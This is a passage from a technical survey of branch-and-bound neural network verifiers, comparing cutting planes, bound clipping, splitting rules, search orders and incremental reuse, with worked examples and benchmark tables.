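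Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cuts from the search itself in a method called BICCOS. In the triangle network, for example, suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input with x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃. Let δ₁₂ and δ₂₃ be the variables that equal 1 when the units for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ are active. No counterexample can have both units active, so the verifier can add the constraint

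δ₁₂ + δ₂₃ ≤ 1

to every other subproblem.

This cut does not help by itself in the tree that produced it. After the split on x₁ and x₂, one half has δ₁₂ = 0, so the cut always holds there. In the other half, the next split has already separated the case that the verifier closed.

BICCOS can avoid this problem in two ways. It removes some of the split decisions from a closed subproblem and checks whether the proof still works, because a cut with fewer variables excludes more of the search space. It also starts by building several shallow trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them. In the triangle, a second tree could close the case x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂. BICCOS then doesn't have to examine that case in the first tree when it reaches the subproblem where x₂ is the smallest input.

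Both steps take time, as does the search for cuts in a MIP solver. Zhou and colleagues compared the number of properties verified by β-CROWN without cuts, by GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts and by BICCOS:

| Benchmark | No cuts | MIP cuts | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 |

MIP cuts account for nearly all of the gain on OVAL's small networks. On the much larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they provide no gain and raise the average time per verified property from 15 to 19 seconds and from 29 to 32 seconds, respectively.

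When the Clip-and-Verify team reran BICCOS and β-CROWN on their own hardware, BICCOS's lead fell from six properties to two on CIFAR-100 and from five to three on TinyImageNet. Faster hardware may explain this, since β-CROWN's average time on CIFAR-100 was about half as long in the rerun.

### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify tightens the bounds on hidden units after each split without repeating the whole analysis. In the small network with two inputs, the bound for the half with z₁ ≤ 0 stayed at −2.78 because the verifier still used the old range for z₂. But z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ ≤ 1, this gives x₁ ≤ 1, and since x₁ ≥ −1, it gives x₂ ≥ 5/7.

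On this smaller box, z₂ is at most about −2.7, so the second unit is inactive. Both units then output 0, and the verifier can close this half of the problem. Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. It shrinks the input box once with a simple formula, then reuses the linear bounds the verifier has already computed for the hidden units. They report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem for one network with three hidden layers, compared with 10 seconds for a full update.

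Complete clipping applies the constraint to each selected unit separately. The exact maximum of z₂ with z₁ ≤ 0 is −3, slightly lower than the maximum over the box alone. With one constraint, the verifier finds this maximum as in a fractional knapsack problem. It sorts the inputs by how much they raise z₂ per unit of the constraint they use up, and takes them in order, starting with those that raise it most. It handles several constraints one after another, which gives a valid bound that may not be the tightest possible.

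On one aircraft instance, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, against about 2.5 seconds for Gurobi, with an average error below 0.001. That is nearly the linear program's precision in about a thousandth of the time.

Complete clipping is not always worth even that much extra time. The table gives the total number of subproblems and the total time over all verified instances, with α,β-CROWN as the baseline. LSNC tests the stability of neural controllers.

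| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On LSNC, full clipping removes 96% of the subproblems, but running time falls by only 27% because each remaining subproblem takes about 20 times as long. On NN4Sys, adding complete clipping to relaxed clipping removes 7% more subproblems but makes the run 2.4 times as long. All three versions verified the same 194 instances there.

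On ACAS Xu, the effect of clipping on running time also depends on the difficulty of the instance. On the easier instances, α,β-CROWN took an average of 1.03 seconds without clipping and 1.10 seconds with full clipping. On one hard instance, the time fell from 19.2 seconds without clipping to 2.6 with relaxed clipping and 3.6 with full clipping. On another, α,β-CROWN timed out without clipping but finished in 7.7 seconds with relaxed clipping and 6.9 with full clipping.

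Clipping helped most on proofs that took many hours. For a controller that stabilises a simulated quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, while full clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion. With a larger set of starting states, only full clipping finished, after 29 hours.

Clipping also works alongside cuts. On CIFAR-100, β-CROWN verified 119 properties, BICCOS 121, β-CROWN with clipping 126, and BICCOS with clipping 131.

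### Choosing an analysis during the run

The best level of precision depends on the instance, so most verifiers try fast methods first. They search for a counterexample, then compute quick bounds, and start splitting only if both are inconclusive. An early stage is worth running if it takes less time than it saves on average. For example, a one-second search that settles a third of the instances, each of which would otherwise take a minute, saves a net average of 19 seconds per instance.

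In VNN-COMP 2026, the SuperSimple baseline settled 46% of the main track's instances with only these first two stages. A verifier that began with an expensive analysis would waste time on many of those instances.

NNV follows the same pattern when it analyzes the outputs a network can reach. It starts with a loose approximation and moves to tighter ones if the result is inconclusive. The last step is an exact analysis, which can become very slow because it splits the set of values at every unstable unit.

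The size of the network can also determine the method. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses an exact MIP for some smaller networks, with bounds for the hidden layers computed by α-CROWN. BICCOS has an automatic mode that enables MIP cuts and the use of several search trees depending on the size of the network and the problem.

BaDNB changes its precision during the search. Its approximate linear program can run for more or fewer steps, and the best number changes because splits tend to improve the bound less as the search gets deeper. BaDNB keeps a running average of how much the bound has recently improved from one subproblem to its parts. It also measures, on one early subproblem, how much the next level of precision would improve the bound. It moves up a level when

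recent gain from splitting < gain from more steps × (current time per bound / new time per bound).

Suppose more steps would raise the bound by 0.10 but take four times as long. Dividing the improvement by four gives 0.025. If recent splits have raised the bound by 0.04 on average, BaDNB keeps its current number of steps. It switches to more steps once that average falls below 0.025.

On the network with 6,244 units, this rule reduced the average number of subproblems from 43,953 to 11,259 and the average time by 28%, from 230 to 166 seconds. (The paper's text gives 40%, which does not match its tables.) On the other two networks, it reduced the average time by 6% and 8%. The rule is a rough guide, since it assumes that one early subproblem is typical of the rest.

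A verifier can also stop tightening a bound once a tighter one would make no difference. When Zhao and colleagues maximise the input of a hidden unit, they stop as soon as the solver proves that it cannot exceed zero. The unit is then inactive, and its output is the same whether the true maximum is −0.1 or −5. They also stop minimising once the lower bound is above zero. The same applies to the network's output. Bunel and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to determine which side of the threshold the minimum lies on.

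## Which part of the problem should be split?

A verifier can reduce the number of subproblems by computing tighter bounds or by choosing its splits well. The two-input network from the previous section shows how much the choice of split matters. Its output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, and the property to verify is that the output is at least −1.5. Before any split, the best linear lower bound is −3.17.

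If the verifier splits on the second unit, it can prove the property on both halves immediately. Where z₂ ≤ 0, the output is ReLU(z₁), which is never negative. Where z₂ ≥ 0, the output is at least z₁ − z₂ = 13 − 4x₁ − 6x₂, which has a minimum of −1. The proof takes three bound computations. If the verifier splits on the first unit instead, the two halves have bounds of −3.17 and −2.78. Neither bound is high enough, so the verifier must also split both halves on the second unit, and the proof takes seven computations. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on trained splitting rules, gives a similar example, in which one split rules out a whole branch and another yields only a relation between two inputs.

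After a useless split, the verifier has to repeat the remaining work in both halves. If a subproblem needs S bound computations, a useless split raises the number to 2S + 1, so earlier useless splits add more work. Suppose the earlier network with ten inputs, which takes 2,047 computations with interval bounds, has an extra input that does not affect the output. Splitting on that input first adds 2,048 computations. Splitting on it in a single subproblem just before the last useful split adds four.

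### Input ranges or ReLU units

Bunel and colleagues give two arguments for splitting input ranges. Halving a range never creates an empty subproblem, but ReLU splits can contradict each other, as z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 do in the network above. Narrower inputs also make it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, while a ReLU split may not help in the layers before it.

A ReLU split removes that unit's approximation error, while an input split usually only shrinks it. For example, the triangle network adds up the differences between three inputs, and its output never exceeds 2. With straight-line bounds, a verifier can prove in 11 computations that the output is at most 2.5, either by splitting ReLUs, which fixes which of two inputs is larger, or by halving input ranges. If the threshold is 2.1, ReLU splits still need only 11 computations, because their final bounds are all 2. Input splits need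 more, because the six boxes left after 11 computations all have a bound of 2.5 and have to be split further.

In practice, the choice depends mostly on the number of inputs. The aircraft networks have five inputs, and Bunel and colleagues' best method on them, BaBSB, splits input ranges. For each input, it computes quick bounds on the two halves, then splits the input whose worse half has the best bound. On a sample of 20 properties, this required about a tenth as many subproblems as always halving the longest range. A simple rule for splitting ReLUs performed about as well as the longest-range rule, so how the method chose each split mattered more than whether it split inputs or ReLUs.

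An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so BaBSB needs 1,568 quick bounds to choose each split, and halving a single pixel's range usually changes little. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on convolutional MNIST networks, BaBSB did much worse than a mixed-integer solver even on easy properties, while their ReLU-splitting method, BaBSR, did better than the solver.

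Input splitting is not always the better choice when a network has few inputs, however. Bunel and colleagues also built small networks, with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the units of each layer are highly correlated, and input splitting did worst on these. When units are correlated, fixing one can fix or nearly fix several others.

Some verifiers use both kinds of split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents an algorithm for verifying controllers that act on a physical system over many time steps. The algorithm splits the ranges of the system's state variables, such as position, as well as the controller's ReLU units.

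A verifier that splits inputs has to choose which one to split. An older rule multiplies the width of each input's range by an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with that input. But a steep slope may occur only in a tiny part of the box, and it is a poor guide to where the relaxation is loose. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* instead estimates how each split would change the bounds l and u of every hidden unit. It then picks the input whose split gives the smallest estimated sum of −l × u over the unstable units. This sum is zero once all units are stable.

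On the aircraft networks, the new rule was faster for eight of the ten properties. For property 3, it cut the number of subproblems from 464 to 164 and the time by 64%. For property 8, it increased the number of subproblems from 95 to 245 and the time by about 22%. The property 8 result comes from a single network that violates the property, so the older rule may have reached a counterexample sooner by luck.

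### BaBSR and FSB

A network for images can have thousands of unstable units, so testing every possible split takes too long. BaBSR, whose name also refers to its splitting rule, scores all of them in one backward pass. Suppose a unit's input has bounds l < 0 < u and constant term b. Let r = u / (u − l), and let ν be the weight of the unit's output in the lower bound, with its sign reversed. The score is

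| min(rνb, (r − 1)νb) − l × r × max(ν, 0) |.

BaBSR gives each unit a score and splits on the unit with the highest one. The first term of the score estimates what happens to the unit's constant when the split makes the unit active or inactive. The last term is the largest gap between the ReLU and the straight line above it, multiplied by the unit's weight when the bound uses that line.

In the two-unit network, the first unit scores 5.5 and the second 1.7, so BaBSR would make the wrong choice. The formula leaves out how a split changes the rest of the bound. Bunel and colleagues found that the terms they kept usually dominate when the weights in each layer are of similar size. They also suspect that the estimates become less reliable deep in the search. On a small MNIST network, BaBSR was well ahead of the mixed-integer solver on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest ones.

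In integer programming, "strong branching" means computing the bounds for every possible split before choosing one. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), from De Palma and colleagues, does this for a shortlist:

1. In each layer, pick the unit with the highest score on a modified BaBSR formula and the unit with the largest weighted gap.
2. For each of these candidates, compute quick bounds on both halves.
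3. Split on the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound.

For a network with 6,244 units in three hidden layers, FSB tests at most six candidates, which takes at most 12 quick bounds. Testing every unit could take 12,488 bounds. In the two-unit network, the modified formula gives scores of 0.5 and 8.7, so FSB would choose the second unit.

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules in the same verifier, on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Timeouts count as one hour.

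| Network | BaBSR: time | BaBSR: subproblems | BaBSR: timeouts | FSB: time | FSB: subproblems | FSB: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 3,172 units | 823 s | 146,700 | 20% | 546 s | 85,434 | 12% |
| Wide, 6,244 units | 524 s | 67,496 | 11% | 247 s | 20,324 | 6% |
| Deep, 6,756 units | 234 s | 15,443 | 4% | 32 s | 1,702 | 0% |

The tests in steps 2 and 3 account for much of the gain. When De Palma and colleagues used only the modified formula, the average time on the deep network rose to 256 seconds, although the number of subproblems fell to 13,573. The formula tended to select units in earlier layers, and this verifier then had to update the bounds of more layers after each split. FSB was also faster than a trained rule on all three networks.

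### Marabou's pseudo-impact rule

Marabou gets its scores from its search for counterexamples, with almost no extra computation. A relaxation allows points where a unit's output y differs from ReLU(z). *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) defines the unit's error as the smaller of y and y − z, which is zero only when the output is correct. A point that satisfies the relaxed constraints with a total error of zero is a real counterexample.

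To look for one, Marabou assumes that each unit is either active or inactive and minimises the resulting total error. It then flips the assumption for one random unit and minimises again. If the minimum changes by Δ, the unit's score, called its pseudo-impact, becomes

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × Δ.

If a unit's first flip changes the total by 8 and its second changes it by 2, its score is 4 after the first flip and 3 after the second. Marabou splits on the unit with the highest score, because fixing it should bring the search closer to a counterexample or a proof.

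Pseudo-impact scores all start at zero and are inaccurate early in the search, so Marabou uses a fixed order for roughly the first three levels of the tree. Pseudo-impact therefore does not help with these early splits, which matter most. With a one-hour limit, Marabou solved 730 of 990 instances using pseudo-impact and 711 using an older rule that estimates how many bounds a split will tighten. On one of the MNIST networks, though, the older rule solved 36 instances and pseudo-impact solved 31.

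### Lookahead

Davis and colleagues extend the idea behind FSB by simulating more than one level of splits. Their method, implemented in Marabou, shortlists the ten units whose bounds leave their state most uncertain. It tries a split on each candidate, uses an existing rule to choose a second split in each half, and updates the bounds. It then undoes the trial splits and carries out the best one.

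The score depends on how many other units become stable. If a split fixes a units in one half and b in the other, its score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes 9 units in one half and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while one that fixes 5 in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. With two levels of splitting, the method applies the same formula to the scores of the two halves.

Balanced splits are preferred because they keep the worst-case search smaller. Suppose each half would otherwise have 20 unstable units. If the split fixes 9 units in the first half and 1 in the second, the search can reach up to 2^11 + 2^19 = 526,336 final regions, almost all of them in the second half. If it fixes 5 in each, the maximum is 2 × 2^15 = 65,536, about an eighth as many.

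Trial splits can also reveal facts that hold without the split. If a unit's input is at least 0.2 in one half and at least 0.5 in the other, it is at least 0.2 everywhere, so the unit is active and the verifier never has to split on it. In Marabou, using these facts reduced the average time on NN4Sys by 33 seconds but did not change the number of NAP instances solved. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because CROWN's choice of lower line can make some bounds looser when others become tighter.

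Lookahead was tested in Marabou with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. Lookahead chose the splits in the top five levels of the tree, and the existing rule chose the rest. The table shows the number of instances solved.

| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
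| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Lookahead's largest gain is on NAP, where Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 instances instead of 30, an increase of 57%. But that was the best result among the nine configurations that Davis and colleagues tried, and in four of the others it solved 36, an increase of 20%. On the four MNIST networks together, lookahead added 19 instances to BaBSR's 1,082 and 10 to pseudo-impact's 1,073. The choice between the two existing rules mattered more on some networks. BaBSR solved 53 more instances than pseudo-impact on the smallest MNIST network and 35 fewer on the next smallest.

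The trial splits slow down easy instances. Lookahead added 2.26 seconds to Marabou's running time on the easy instance mentioned earlier, but saved 471.36 seconds on the hard one. In a mixture of just these two types, lookahead would reduce the total time if at least one instance in 209 were hard.

### Why verifiers make expensive choices only near the top

Looking two levels ahead for ten candidate splits takes up to 60 bound computations, because each candidate produces two halves and four quarters. The top five levels of a tree contain at most 31 splits, so lookahead adds at most 1,860 computations there. In a search with 50,000 splits, lookahead at every split would add up to three million. A split near the bottom affects only a few subproblems, so even a perfect choice saves little computation.

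The α,β-CROWN experiments support this reasoning. In them, Davis and colleagues used lookahead for the first few rounds of splitting and FSB after that. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, proofs that required splitting took an average of 14.8 seconds with FSB alone, 11.9 with one round of lookahead, 11.5 with five and 13.7 with ten. On TinyImageNet, the times for the same settings were 26.1, 24.7, 22.7 and 24.9 seconds.

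FSB tests so few candidates that it can test them at every split without adding much running time. In De Palma and colleagues' verifier, choosing splits took a negligible share of the running time.

### Splitting on sets of changed pixels

FocusBranch, the few-pixel verifier from Deng and colleagues, must cover about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels when five pixels of an MNIST image may change. A single box containing all the altered images would let every pixel vary over its full range, so the set of pixels that may change is the natural thing to split.

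Each subproblem consists of a set S of pixels and a number m. If the image has exactly ε changed pixels, at least m of them must lie in S. FocusBranch can split a subproblem in two ways:

- It can replace S with smaller sets that together contain every group of m pixels from S. For m = 2, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs from {1, 3, 7, 8}.
- When S has exactly m pixels, it can add one more changed pixel. In an image with eight pixels, the pair {1, 3} leads to six subproblems, one for each remaining pixel.

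These restrictions also tighten the bounds. Without them, a linear bound has to cover the case where the ε most influential pixels change, but in a subproblem at least m of the changed pixels must come from S. Before starting, FocusBranch samples subproblems of different sizes, estimates how often it can prove them and how long each takes, and picks the starting point with the lowest predicted time.

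Across 13 networks, FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances, most with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. When five pixels could change, it verified 641 of 740 instances, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier verifier. On one network with 70 instances, it verified 61 using both kinds of split, 56 using only the first and 49 using only the second.

The new splits account for only part of FocusBranch's lead, because it also processes many subproblems at once, which the earlier verifier cannot do. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 274 instances and the earlier verifier 196, and Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit to this batching. The splits matter more on fully connected networks, where the counts were 367 and 179.

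### Do faster splits lead to more verdicts?

On standard image benchmarks, better splitting sometimes saves time without settling many more instances, as in Davis and colleagues' comparison of FSB and lookahead in α,β-CROWN. The times below are averages over proofs that required splitting.

| Network | Instances | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | Time with FSB | Time with lookahead | Change |
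|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 112 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s | −16% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 59 | 60 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s | −8% |
| CNN-A-Mix (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 83 | 83 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s | −21% |
| CNN-B-Adv (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 93 | 93 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s | −16% |
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 200 | 141 | 141 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s | −22% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 129 | 130 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s | −13% |

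The paper lists speed-ups of 15% to 24%, but its average times imply reductions of 8% to 22%. Lookahead solved only two more of the 1,072 instances, 619 instead of 617.

A modest speed-up can only add verdicts for instances that would have finished soon after the time limit. If every run takes 20% less time, a limit of 360 seconds covers instances that used to take up to 450 seconds. Most of the solved instances here took far less than 360 seconds, and the unsolved ones may need far more than 450.

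The saving is also small as a share of the whole experiment. Lookahead reduced the total time on solved instances by about 14%, from 9,785 to 8,420 seconds. But if all unsolved runs continued to their time limits, the timeouts took about 40 hours with either rule, and the total including them fell by only 1.3%. The saving makes almost no difference to someone measuring certified accuracy on a test set. It is more useful to someone who needs many verdicts that the verifier can already reach, such as those for a verified explanation.

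The objection is weaker against splitting rules in general. FSB already simulates one level of splits, so lookahead had a strong rule to improve on. Replacing BaBSR with FSB cut timeouts on the wide CIFAR-10 network from 11% to 6%. The choice of test instances contributed to that larger gain, however, because their radii had been set to give each property a certain difficulty for BaBSR. This left out properties that every verifier solves easily and those that hardly any can solve.

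## In what order should subproblems be searched, and what can later runs reuse?

A splitting rule determines how a verifier divides a subproblem, but the verifier also has to choose which open subproblem to work on next. The simplest order is breadth-first, which finishes each level of the tree before starting the next.

If the property holds, the verifier has to close every branch, so with a fixed splitting rule and fixed bounds it processes the same subproblems in any order. If the property is violated, the order determines how soon the verifier finds a counterexample and can stop.

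Suppose a tree has ten levels of splits and only one of its 1,024 final regions reveals a counterexample. Breadth-first search has to process the 1,023 subproblems above those regions first, so it needs between 1,024 and 2,047 bound computations. A search that follows the right branch at every level needs only 21, one for the whole problem and two for each of the ten splits. At one second per computation, this search takes 21 seconds, while breadth-first search takes at least 17 minutes and would time out under a 1,000-second limit. If the property holds instead, both searches need all 2,047 computations.

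The order can also affect a proof if the verifier uses information from one branch in another. In BICCOS, for example, a cut from one subproblem can close others elsewhere in the tree, so finding a strong cut early saves work. Marabou's pseudo-impact scores change as the search goes on, so a different order can lead to different splits.

### Going first to likely counterexamples

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present a verifier called ABONN that goes first to the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. It judges this partly by the lower bound p on a quantity that must stay positive for the property to hold. A bound far below zero suggests a real violation. ABONN also considers depth, because each split removes some approximation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is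 more likely to reflect a real violation. An open subproblem at depth d, in a network with K ReLUs, gets the score

λ × d/K + (1 − λ) × p/p_min,

where p_min is the lowest bound and λ is 0.5 by default. A closed subproblem scores minus infinity, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores plus infinity.

ABONN uses these scores in a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play games such as Go:

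1. Start at the root of the tree.
2. If the current subproblem already has two halves, move to the half with the higher value of score + c × √(2 ln N / n). Here N is the number of subproblems in the current subtree, n is the number in that half's subtree, and c is 0.2. Repeat until reaching a subproblem without halves.
3. Split that subproblem, compute a bound for each half and score both.
4. Give every subproblem on the path back to the root the higher score of its two halves, and return to step 1.

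In the paper's small example, the whole problem has a bound of −2.7 and its halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Breadth-first search splits both halves and finds a counterexample among the four resulting subproblems, after seven bound computations in total. ABONN splits the −2.65 half first and finds the same counterexample after five.

The square-root term in step 2 keeps the search from staying in one branch for too long. In the example, it starts at 0.30 for both halves. After ABONN splits the −2.65 half, the term falls to 0.21 for that half and rises to 0.36 for the other. The subproblem with the counterexample has a bound of −2. If that counterexample had been spurious, the values without the depth term would have been about 0.58 for the −2.65 half and about 0.83 for the other, so ABONN would have switched branches.

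In a large network, ABONN ranks subproblems almost entirely by their bounds. At depth 20 in a network with 6,244 ReLUs, the depth term adds only 0.0016 to a subproblem's score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

### Greedy search and simulated annealing

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses the same score in a tool called Oliva, which has two variants. The greedy variant leaves out the square-root term and always moves to the half with the higher score.

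The other variant borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. It keeps a "temperature" T, which starts at 1 and falls by 1% each time the search returns to the root. At each step down the tree, it picks a half at random with probability exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the two halves' scores. Otherwise, it takes the half with the higher score.

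In ABONN's example, the two halves' scores differ by 0.024. This variant would choose the lower-scoring half 49% of the time at the start, 47% after 100 rounds and about 1% after 500 rounds, so its early search is almost random when scores are this close. It never enters a closed half while the other is open, because the gap between their scores is then infinite.

Both papers compare the new orders with a breadth-first search that uses the same bounds and splitting rule, under a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The table shows the number of problems settled.

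| Test | Problems | Breadth-first | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 248 |
| Oliva (greedy), MNIST | 178 | 161 | 162 |
| Oliva (greedy), CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 377 |

The new search orders made almost no difference on MNIST but more than tripled the number of verdicts on CIFAR-10. But breadth-first search is a weak baseline for violated properties because it reaches deep counterexamples last. Both papers include α,β-CROWN, which settled 110 of the 336 CIFAR-10 problems in the ABONN test and 176 of the 512 in the Oliva test. However, the papers list an eight-core processor and no GPU, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs.

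Across all 690 problems, Oliva's greedy variant had a median speed-up of 2.2 over breadth-first search and a maximum of 81. On its worst problem, it took about 50 times as long. The likely reason is that the property was violated and breadth-first search happened to find a counterexample early, while the greedy search followed a misleading score.

The annealing variant settled 11 problems that the greedy one did not, but missed 40 that the greedy one settled. Its main advantage is that rerunning it with a different random seed may settle a problem it missed. Among 34 violated problems, repeated runs found counterexamples for several hard ones on which ABONN failed. Repeated runs use more computing time, but on one of these problems ABONN still found no counterexample when allowed to continue past the limit.

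### Results for violated properties and for proofs

Where the two papers report violated properties separately from those that hold, most of the gain is on the violated ones. On properties that hold, Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search, as expected. ABONN also took about as long on a small MNIST network, but on a deep CIFAR-10 network it was faster even on properties that hold.

Fukuda and colleagues suspect that ABONN's search order led the splitting rule to better choices, but they leave the question to future work. The order could have had this effect only if the rule uses information from outside the subproblem it is splitting, because otherwise it would make the same choice whenever the search reached that subproblem.

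A later comparison shows the difference between the two tasks more clearly. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Oliva, α,β-CROWN and two variants of their own tool, BMINER, on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems with a 1,000-second limit.

| Tool | "Holds" | "Violated" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
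| BMINER, exponential | 366 | 8 | 374 |
| BMINER, gradient | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva found six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer properties. Its search order is unlikely to explain the missing proofs. A more likely cause is that Oliva solves linear programs with Gurobi, which usually takes longer than α,β-CROWN's bound propagation.

Running both tools on every property would settle at least 408 of the 500, because the 364 that α,β-CROWN proved and the 44 that Oliva refuted cannot overlap. This could take up to twice as long per property, but it would add at least 37 verdicts, compared with BMINER's 14.

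### Skipping subproblems on the way to a proof

BMINER can shorten proofs because a proof needs bounds only for the final regions of the tree, so the verifier can skip some of the subproblems above them. Each split usually raises the lower bound, so along a path down the tree the bound starts negative and eventually becomes positive. Ren and colleagues call the point where the sign changes the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every step until it reaches that point, whereas BMINER fixes several units at once and skips the steps in between.

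BMINER's exponential variant checks the bound at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on splits below the starting node until the bound is positive, then uses binary search to find the smallest number of splits that makes it positive. Suppose a path from the root needs 30 splits. Checking one split at a time takes 31 bound computations. The exponential variant computes seven bounds, at depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and then four more between 16 and 32, or 11 in total. On a path that needs only three splits, it computes five bounds instead of four.

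The gradient variant assumes that the bound rises at a steady rate. If the bound is −3 at the root and −2 after four splits, it should reach zero after 12 splits in total, so BMINER checks that depth next and then corrects its estimate.

When BMINER closes a region, it adds the other half of every split along the path to its list, so the search still covers every input. Its proofs are therefore sound even if the bound sometimes falls after a split, as it can in α,β-CROWN. On four of the five networks that Ren and colleagues tested, at least 97% of paths had no such fall, compared with 72% on the fifth.

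If the tree stays the same, BMINER can avoid less than half of the bound computations, because a tree with L final regions has only L − 1 subproblems above them, and a proof still needs a bound for each final region. The saving shrinks if the tree grows, which can happen because BMINER picks several units from one set of scores, while an ordinary verifier scores the units again after each split.

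The measured savings fit this limit. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the gradient variant reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, and the exponential variant reduced it by about 4%. The gradient variant's largest saving was 44.7%. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer, because it jumped past the boundary and had to search backwards.

Most of BMINER's benefit comes from long paths, so it has little to skip when a tree has almost none. On one problem, for paths of 16 to 40 splits, the gradient variant averaged 6.3 bound computations per path and the exponential variant averaged 11.2.

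### Batches on a GPU

Verifiers that run on GPUs process many subproblems at once, so their order matters less. The one that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use for verified explanations handles up to 2,000 at a time, enough to fit any level of the ten-level tree above into one batch. Breadth-first search would then find the counterexample in at most 11 rounds, as many as a search that always follows the right branch. Its rounds would take somewhat longer because they contain more subproblems, but the other search would lose most of the advantage of needing only 21 computations instead of 1,024 or more.

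When subproblems are processed in batches, their order matters only once more are open than fit in one batch. In the Oliva tests, more than half of the breadth-first trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems, so on a GPU with enough memory, most of them would never have more open subproblems than fit in a batch. The large speed-ups from ABONN and Oliva may therefore shrink on GPUs, except on problems with much larger trees.

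BMINER is hard to batch for a different reason. Each check along a path depends on the result of the previous one, so a GPU cannot run all of a path's checks at once. It could work on many paths in parallel, but Ren and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Reusing the split tree

People often run a verifier on a series of similar problems. A developer may retrain a network and verify it again, or a researcher may test one image at several radii. A verifier that starts from scratch each time repeats much of the same search.

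In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues reuse the tree of splits from one network to verify an updated version of it. Their tool, IVAN, can do this because the tree lists only which units to split, and the updated network has the same units. They found that the tree stays the same if the weights change by no more than a certain amount.

In their small example, verifying the original network takes four splits and nine bound computations, and produces a tree with five final regions. The same tree works for the updated network, so a verifier that starts from the final regions needs only five computations. As with BMINER, this skips only the subproblems higher in the tree, so it saves less than half of the bound computations if the tree stays the same.

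Reusing a tree in this way can never lead to a false proof, because the final regions together cover every input for any network with the same units, and the verifier computes a new bound for each region. However, an unsuitable tree wastes time.

### Reusing learned conflicts

A verifier can save more work by reusing conclusions as well as splits, but this is sound only under certain conditions. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) do this in Marabou. Whenever the verifier closes a branch, it records the branch's defining unit states as a conflict, meaning no counterexample can have all of those states at once.

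A conflict remains valid for a later question if the network is the same and the new question is narrower, meaning that it adds no allowed inputs and no outputs that count as violations. Any counterexample to the narrower question would also be a counterexample to the original, so it cannot have the combination of states that the conflict rules out.

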